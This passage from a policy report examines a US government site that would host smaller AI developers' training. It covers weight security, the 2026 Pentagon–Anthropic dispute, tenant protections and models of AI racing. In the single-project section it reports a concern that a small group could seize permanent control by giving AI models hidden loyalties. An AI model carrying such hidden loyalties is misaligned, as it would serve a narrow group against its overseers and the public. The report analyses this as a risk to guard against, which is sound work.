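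The bill defines a covered model by what it can do and has no exemption for small companies. The minimum fine is the same for every developer, so 30 days of minimum fines would total $3 million. That is 1.5 per cent of the annual budget of a developer that spends $200 million, and 0.015 per cent for one that spends $20 billion.

A rule like this would also conflict with the security of a hosted site. At the cap of 1 megabyte a second used earlier, a 2-terabyte model takes 23 days to transfer out, so the tenant would have to start sending it 44 days before release. The host could use encrypted disks instead, but either method puts a complete second copy in another building. The Congressional Research Service also warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models.

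It would be safer for NSA to test the model on site, where its testers could still measure the model's hacking ability without moving the weights. A hosting programme could ask Congress to accept on-site testing as compliance, which would also give small developers a reason to become tenants.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence of how the US government treats a developer that refuses a demand is its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, described most fully in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

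Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, and once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see how officials used it.

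In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The dispute then moved quickly:

- **24 February 2026.** Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.
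- **27 February.** Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company, but also announced that it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.
- **26 March.** A federal judge in California suspended the measures.
- **8 April.** An appeals court in Washington, which was hearing a separate challenge under another law, refused to suspend the designation.
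- **27 August.** The California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.
- **25 September.** The Washington court upheld the designation, with one judge dissenting.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

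The government argued that a supplier should not control how the armed forces fight. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. That is a reasonable position for a customer, which can buy elsewhere if it dislikes the terms. The California judge agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that the penalties went far beyond that. The argument would not apply to the government as a host, since the armed forces would not be relying on its tenants' models.

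### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Most of the figures for Anthropic's losses are forecasts. In March Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" (The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). According to the court record, more than 100 business customers did contact Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

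The loss was probably smaller than Rao feared. The forecast was part of Anthropic's case for emergency relief, which the California judge granted within weeks. *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published by the company's chief executive on 5 March, had said that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected (Amodei, 2026). The Washington court saw some evidence that the refusal had helped Anthropic. Its April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), quotes a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that the company had reached second place in the app store.

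Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by June, according to the news aggregator Particle News. It might have grown even faster without the dispute, but the company was clearly not crippled. In October Anthropic still told investors that the conflict could cause "significant reputational harm". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Companies list almost every possible risk in such documents, so these warnings are weak evidence of actual losses.

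The same treatment would be much harder for a smaller developer to survive. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. A developer that spends $200 million a year would lose half its budget if it lost that much.

### What a prospective tenant can learn from it

The dispute was with the Pentagon, but other agencies acted on the president's instruction within days. One of them, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Livermore and the other weapons laboratories, paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. If the agency had been hosting an Anthropic training run, the same instruction could have halted it.

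The first court order took 27 days. At $2 per chip-hour, a tenant with 5,000 idle chips would have wasted about $6.5 million in that time, before legal fees. A tenant that won in court might still not get its place back. The California judge left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, so a host that simply declined to renew a tenancy might be acting lawfully.

Officials can also use powers outside any contract. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide, and they were offline for 19 days, according to *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from the investor newsletter Weiss Ratings. Even parts of the NSA lost access. The government later lifted the restrictions, but a similar order at a hosted site could shut out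 a large part of a tenant's research team in the middle of a run.

The Pentagon also based its designation partly on the fear that Anthropic might secretly alter its models, which the Pentagon called a "black box". A host could use the same reasoning to demand that tenants open their models for inspection. The California judge found no evidence for the fear, but the Washington court held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. Until the full court acts, it is unclear how much the law protects tenants.

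Anthropic came through partly because its weights, chips and most of its customers were outside the government's control. A tenant that did all its training at a government site would depend on the government for its chips, its staff's access and the safety of its weights. It could reduce that dependence by keeping its everyday research on commercial machines, but its methods would then be less secure.

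### Whether fear of access would keep developers away

The reactions to Anthropic's treatment are the closest evidence of deterrence, but they come from customers and contractors, not developers who had to decide whether to accept a government host. Trade associations told the California court that their members had ended contracts, frozen partnerships, and feared similar treatment. Those members were mostly trying to keep their government business, so the fear made them avoid Anthropic rather than the government.

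Other AI companies were also willing to work with the government. The Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements with eight companies only two months after the designation. Anthropic itself kept briefing officials on Mythos and gave government partners access to it. These companies were large or had large backers, and selling a finished model is less risky than training one on the buyer's machines. Still, their behaviour suggests that developers will tolerate a lot when the government offers something they want.

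Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures that the NSA was collecting data from American internet companies are another possible comparison. American cloud providers went on to lead the world market, although many people had predicted that foreign customers would abandon them. Some customers may have left without slowing the providers' growth much. Cloud customers also had few alternatives of similar quality, while a developer that distrusts a government host can stay on a commercial cloud with weaker security.

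A programme could get better evidence before it builds anything by showing likely tenants two draft contracts, one with strong limits on government access and one with ordinary laboratory terms, and asking which they would sign and for how many chips. If ten developers would sign the stronger contract and only four the ordinary one, the limits would determine whether the site gets the eight tenants it needs to break even.

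### The reply that developers already share their models

Supporters of government hosting can point out that the leading companies already give the government early access to their models, and that copies of Claude run on the Pentagon's systems. If those arrangements are acceptable, keeping a model in a government building may seem little different.

Government testing has helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix security flaws, which is a good reason not to reject all government access. But a company that shares a finished model chooses the version, the date and the recipient. A government that hosts a developer's work would hold everything produced along the way, including the training code, logs, early checkpoints and any versions without safeguards, and could learn how to build the model as well as how to use it.

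Few smaller developers have as much experience dealing with security agencies as Anthropic and OpenAI. They also have less to bargain with than Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon wanted badly enough to keep negotiating after it had blacklisted the company.

A sensible rule is that a tenant should face no demand for access that it wouldn't face in its own building. If testing is voluntary for developers elsewhere, it should be voluntary for tenants, and refusing should not affect their access to chips or the renewal of their tenancy. If Congress makes testing compulsory for all developers, tenants should comply on the same terms.

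### Confidential computing and tenant-held keys

Confidential computing lets a tenant use the host's chips without trusting the host's administrators. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When a job starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with that key.
3. The tenant's own computer, outside the host's control, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
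4. If they match, the tenant sends the key that unlocks the weights through an encrypted connection.
5. The chip works on the weights in a protected area that the host's software can't read, and encrypts data that leaves it.

An administrator who changed the software to copy the weights would also change the fingerprint, and the tenant would keep the key.

Confidential computing is a good defence against a curious administrator but a poor one against a government host determined to get in. The commercial versions that Thiergart and colleagues examined don't guarantee protection against physical access to the chips, which the host has. The tenant has to trust the chip maker, which may be subject to the same government's orders. Confidential computing also can't hide a run's power use or stop the host from turning the machines off.

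Limiting access to tenants' code makes the host's security work harder, because a host that can't read the code can't check it for functions that leak the weights. A cap on outgoing data avoids this problem, since the equipment only has to count bytes. For code review, the host and tenant could agree on an outside firm that reads the code and tells the host only whether it passed.

**Tenant-held keys for stored data** are simpler and probably more valuable. The tenant encrypts every checkpoint and backup with a key that it keeps elsewhere, perhaps split so that any two of three senior employees can use it. If officials seize the disks or the tenancy ends badly, the government gets files it can't read. The laboratory rule that gives the government rights in data left behind would then do much less harm.

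Encrypted storage doesn't protect the copy in use, which the chips must be able to read during training. The tenant should therefore be able to stop its own job remotely and erase the key from the machines. A court or an emergency order could still force the tenant's employees to hand over the key, but officials would then have to confront the tenant openly. The tenant also takes on a risk, because it couldn't read its own backups if it lost the key.

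### Audits, legal firewalls and exit rights

**An independent audit** can show whether the host's staff looked at models or data they shouldn't have. The auditor should work for neither the host's department nor any agency that uses AI models, and should get the login and door records directly. The security plan for Microsoft's Pentagon cloud did not mention the engineers in China, so an auditor who read only the host's documents would have missed them.

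The host should report how often staff entered a tenant's room or systems without a matching repair request or the tenant's consent, and how many government requests for tenant data it received and met. Audits usually detect the copying of a model only after it has happened, and an agency may classify the access that an auditor most needs to see. At least one auditor for each site should therefore have a high enough clearance to examine classified requests, and should report the totals to Congress.

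A **legal firewall** is a rule that the host may use tenants' data only to run and protect the site, and may not pass it to other agencies. The rule should bind the operator as well as officials, with penalties for individuals who break it and fixed damages for the tenant. An executive order is too weak, as the closing provisions of Order 14409 show. A statute is better, and could be the same one that gives the host its legal authority.

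Even a statutory protection may not last through an emergency. US law forbids the Census Bureau from sharing people's individual answers with other agencies. In 1942 Congress lifted an earlier version of that protection, and the bureau gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. Tenants can reasonably assume that legal limits on government access will hold in ordinary times, but Congress could remove them in a war, when the government would most want the models. Encryption would still work after such a change, but officials could use the new law to demand the keys.

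**Exit rights** give a tenant some power when other safeguards fail. The contract should let the tenant leave without penalty if the host changes the access rules, an agency demands its model, or an audit finds unauthorised access. It should also bar the host from requiring a departing tenant to keep providing services, as Hegseth tried to do with Anthropic.

A right to leave is of little use to a tenant with nowhere to go. Moving to an ordinary cloud would remove much of the protection the tenant came for, and could require rewriting code for different chips. The tenant can prepare by keeping an encrypted backup with another provider and making sure its code runs there. Once a year, it could restore the latest backup on a few of that provider's machines and record how many days pass before training resumes.

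## Deciding how many developers to support without intensifying a race

Cheap protection from spies could keep some companies training their own models when they would otherwise have given up. That is the programme's purpose, but each extra competitor gives the others another rival to fear, and developers that fear losing tend to move faster and spend less on safety. Protecting small developers could therefore make a disaster with a powerful model more likely.

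### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a simple model:

1. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
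4. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is the worst outcome for every team.

A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster with n teams is

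**risk = 1 − μ/(e × n)**

or zero if μ is at least e × n. The table sets e to 1.

| Teams | Risk when μ = 1 | Risk when μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them will win. With e at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 per cent when μ is 5.

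The model assumes that a new team is as likely as any other to be the best, which is rarely true of a small developer. In a version where every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up matters. With e at 1, a gap of 0.6 gives a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If a programme helped the runner-up narrow the gap to 0.2, the risk would rise to 80 per cent, but helping a developer that stayed in fifth place would not change the risk. The model also leaves out theft. A state that steals an AI model can use it to join the race, so a badly protected developer may add another competitor.

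*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a more detailed race in which each lab decides how many of its chips to use for making models more capable. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. The fifth lab adds no risk because four labs already use as many chips for this purpose as the model allows. These figures are illustrative, since Gan fitted the model to the 75 per cent, which came from another group's scenario.

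Five American companies that train their own models signed a White House safety accord in September 2026. With that many competitors, Gan's model, read literally, implies that one more would make no difference. But that result depends on assuming that the total danger at a given pace doesn't change with the number of labs. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed danger of its own, total risk rises with every lab added, up to the five the calculation covers.

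*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. It can also make the result safer if there are few enough firms, but above a critical number of firms it makes the result more dangerous. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them. A host that covers part of a developer's security costs is giving it more resources, so the model supports helping a few developers well, though nobody knows the critical number for the real industry.

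### Whether cheap security would add competitors

The race argument depends on the assumption that security costs keep developers out. At present they mostly don't, because a company that can't afford SL4 can train its model anyway and accept the risk of theft. Chips are a much larger barrier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, far beyond any start-up's means.

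Security would become a real barrier to entry if a law made SL4 compulsory. A host's admissions policy would then determine which small companies stayed in business and largely set the number of competitors. Without such a law, cheap chips would add more competitors than cheap security would, because they let a company train a larger model than it could otherwise afford. Charging tenants the market price for chips therefore limits the programme's effect on the race and keeps its accounts clear.

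Too few companies may enter the market, or too many. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. It also finds that a race to the bottom, in which firms release products too early, is more likely when their technologies are closely related. A shared site could make its tenants' technologies more closely related. For example, if the host wrote one secure software platform for everybody, the tenants' models could end up with similar flaws. The host should therefore let tenants use other software if it passes review.

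### Whether a longer lead would calm the race

Supporters of hosting reply that theft makes developers race. If China can copy American models, the American lead is smaller than it looks, and the leading companies have less time to pause for safety work. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They think better security probably reduces racing, but concede that if model weights were very easy to steal, the United States would have less reason to race, since China would soon have whatever it built.

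A longer lead lets the leading developer pause but doesn't ensure that it will. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. In the cautious outcome, the leader moves ahead and then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. But if the firms expect little danger, both race throughout. A company that doubts the risks would probably use a longer lead to earn more money.

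A longer lead could also make the follower more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that position in the race affected how safely people played, though this came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game in which players' unsafe choices endangered only themselves. But *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier theoretical work in which a competitor that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk. It is unclear which response to expect from a Chinese laboratory.

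The argument that protecting weights preserves the American lead is also weaker for smaller developers. If an American developer's model is a year behind the best and a foreign state is only six months behind, the state gains little from stealing it. Protecting weights therefore does most for the American lead when the developer is close to the front. But developers close to the front are also the most likely to push the leader into racing if the host helps them grow. A host can reduce this conflict by protecting such a developer without giving it more chips than it already had.

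### What admission conditions can achieve

A host can refuse applicants and set conditions for those it accepts, such as testing for dangerous abilities, a limit on the size of training runs or a duty to pause. These conditions can keep the programme from adding much to the race, but they can't slow the leading companies outside the programme.

In Gan's model, if one of three equal labs almost stops its capability research, the others slow down only partly, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A common rule that held all three to the same pace would cut the risk to 6 per cent. Restraint by a small tenant would presumably reduce the risk less than restraint by an equal lab.

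Requiring more safety work helps, but developers can offset part of the benefit by moving more chips into capability research. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its chips cut the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, and the risk would have fallen further if the labs had not done this. A limit on the size of training runs is harder to offset, and the host can enforce it by counting chip-hours without reading any code.

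If strict conditions cause delays, a developer may decide the protection isn't worth it and train in an ordinary cloud, where its model would be easier to steal. The host could ask tenants to accept pacing limits that take effect only when the largest developers accept them too. Tenants would then not fall behind those rivals by signing, and the host would already have a way to enforce a national rule if Congress passed one.

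Reckless applicants are a harder problem. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If that developer already has the chips to train its model, turning it away doesn't remove it from the race and leaves a dangerous model poorly protected, so the host should probably admit it, at a higher price and with closer supervision. If it needs the host's chips to compete, refusing it is safer.

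The models differ on whether **transparency** reduces risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that the less teams knew about one another's capabilities, the lower the risk. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide progress, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. The results probably differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's respond to one another continually. Real developers watch one another for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide. A secure site makes it easier to conceal a powerful AI model, so tenants should have to report promptly when a model passes set capability thresholds. An independent body could tell other developers that a threshold has been passed without revealing who passed it or how.

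### One Western project or several

The strictest limit on entry would be to allow a single project. Davidson and Hadshar compare one Western AGI project with several. They call development centralized only if a single project does all the initial large-scale training, so a country where regulators approve each company's training runs doesn't count as centralized.

A single project would have no Western rivals, but this may reduce racing only modestly, because regulation could also slow several competing companies, and rivals sometimes compete to look safer. A single project could ease or intensify the race with China. Combining all the West's chips might lengthen the American lead, but China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the model weights.

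A single project would have fewer security systems for attackers to break into than several separate projects, and more money and government help to defend them. But it would be a more attractive target, and if it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it could have more staff and buildings to protect.

Davidson and Hadshar's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose misconduct, and little commercial pressure to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president and other officials would have only one project to deal with. Davidson and Hadshar worry that a small group could use such a project to seize permanent control, perhaps by giving its models hidden loyalties. They doubt that any checks and balances on the project would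 hold once it became very powerful.

They tentatively conclude that one project would probably be worse than several, though they stress how uncertain this is. This conclusion depends partly on their belief that the US government could secure several projects, either by providing the security or by requiring it. They list this belief as one of the main things they could be wrong about.

Shared hosting is one way to test that belief. If a government can protect five developers to SL4, the security argument for merging them is much weaker. If it tries and fails, those who want a single project will have better evidence for their position.

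In the note's online discussion, one commenter argued that each extra project is another chance to build a dangerous AI, and that one bad result could outweigh several good ones. Someone, apparently Davidson, replied that one responsible developer could also save the rest by finding a safety method that others could copy. Another person replying from the authors' side thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. Both sides are guessing, but even these defenders of several projects don't want as many as possible.

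### The weakest project and the shared target

Another commenter objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, and that more projects mean more people who could leak or spy. The reply on the paper's behalf was that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, and that the US government would probably be able to provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, to two to five projects.

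The objection is right about a thief who needs only one model and can choose among several equally good ones. The commenter who had called each extra project another chance to build a dangerous AI illustrated this with invented numbers. If a thief has a 50 per cent chance of success against a single project, but only 33 per cent against each of three because its effort is divided, it still has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding against at least one of the three.

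A shared site has a different weakness, since one successful attack could expose every tenant. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have their own site, and each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of theft every year. The other option is one site shared by all five. It has better defences but attracts more determined attackers, so its yearly chance of theft is 10 per cent.

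| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Expected number of developers robbed |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate sites | 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Shared site, where a thief takes all five models | 10% | 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 |
| Shared site, where a thief takes two models on average | 10% | 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 |

The chance of at least one theft matters most when the first stolen copy does most of the harm. For example, if all five models could help someone build a biological weapon, a thief who has one gains little from stealing the other four. By this measure, the shared site is better if its yearly chance of theft is below 22.6 per cent.

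The expected number of developers robbed matters more when each theft does separate harm, for example because one model is good at hacking and another at designing chips, or because each theft might bankrupt the developer. If one attack exposes everyone, a shared site does no worse by this measure only if its chance of theft is no higher than the 5 per cent at each separate site. The same is true of sabotage, because an attacker who corrupts a shared system could damage five models at once.

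Separating tenants inside the building improves the second measure without affecting the first. In this example, the shared site is better by both measures if a successful thief takes fewer than 2.5 models on average. This is a strong reason to pay for separate rooms, exits and management networks, even though they reduce the savings from sharing.

The separate sites may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. If all five use the same chips and software, one undisclosed flaw could let an attacker into all of them.

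Real developers also differ in how well they protect themselves. If one of the five separate sites has a 20 per cent chance of theft and the others stay at 5, the chance of at least one theft rises from 22.6 to 34.8 per cent. Bringing the weak site down to 5 per cent would cut that chance by 12.2 percentage points, while making one of the stronger sites perfectly safe would cut it by only 3.4. If a weak developer will train a dangerous model anyway, the weakest-project objection is an argument for helping it. But if it would stop without help, helping it adds a target. For example, a sixth separate site at 5 per cent would raise the chance of at least one theft from 22.6 to 26.5 per cent.

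### Whether a shared site could become a single state project

Belfield proposes starting with something like a hosted site, in a process that could end with a single project. The United States, its allies and private companies would buy chips together and build a pilot site secure enough to resist foreign spies. If the pilot went well, they would build larger sites for each new generation of models. Private and national projects would join because the partnership would get the most advanced chips first, and eventually perhaps exclusively. The plan would not require a law banning others from training frontier models. Belfield expects it to reduce the number of projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and acknowledges that this would concentrate power.

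A US president might also be able to do this without allies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services needed for national defence. By taking the necessary chips, the government could in effect stop frontier training outside its own project without nationalising any company. People disagree about whether this would work, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

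A site for smaller developers would be a poor starting point for a takeover, because the best models and most of the chips would be elsewhere. It would still make a later merger easier by giving the government trained staff, an approved building and experience running large numbers of chips. The danger would grow sharply if the site admitted the leading companies or the host began training its own models.

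Congress could reduce this risk when it authorises the host. The law could forbid the host from training its own frontier models and guarantee that refusing a tenancy won't affect a company's right to buy chips. Some of the safeguards that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a single project would also be worth including. One is a board of technical experts that Congress empowers to approve or block major training decisions. Another is a procedure that lets technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause. A later Congress could repeal these rules, but it would have to do so openly.

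### Entry limits and signs of failure

The programme should admit developers that already train models worth protecting, and avoid creating new ones to use its capacity. It could limit the cost of each training run to a tenth of that of the largest known run. If the largest run cost $500 million, a tenant could spend up to $50 million on a run. Using 5,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $22 million, well within the limit.

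| Rule | Sign that it is working | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only developers that trained such models before the programme began | Tenants train about as many models as they had planned | Investors fund new companies because they expect a place at the site |
| Limit tenants' training runs | The gap between tenants and the leaders stays wide | A tenant becomes the leader's closest rival, or the leaders cite tenants' progress as a reason to hurry |
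| Fix the number of tenants, and let only an outside body raise it | The host leaves places empty when it has no suitable applicants | The host lowers its standards to fill idle chips |
| Require prompt reports of dangerous abilities | Reports arrive before a model goes into use | Outsiders discover an ability before the host hears of it |
| Keep tenancy voluntary | Some tenants leave and go on training elsewhere | Developers can't get advanced chips unless they join |

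The third rule conflicts with the site's finances. Under the earlier assumptions, the site needs about eight tenants to break even, and with five it would cost $150 million a year more than it saved. A government that wants to limit entry should budget for that loss at the start, or the host will face constant pressure to recruit more tenants.

The most useful test is what happens to the developers that the host turns away. If they go on training similar models with weaker security, the programme is mainly protecting competitors that would have existed anyway, and there is a good case for admitting more of them. If most of them stop, the programme is probably keeping its tenants in the race, and each new place adds a competitor. The host should follow rejected applicants for at least two years and publish how many are still training models. There may be only a handful of rejected applicants,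 so the result would be weak evidence in the first few years.
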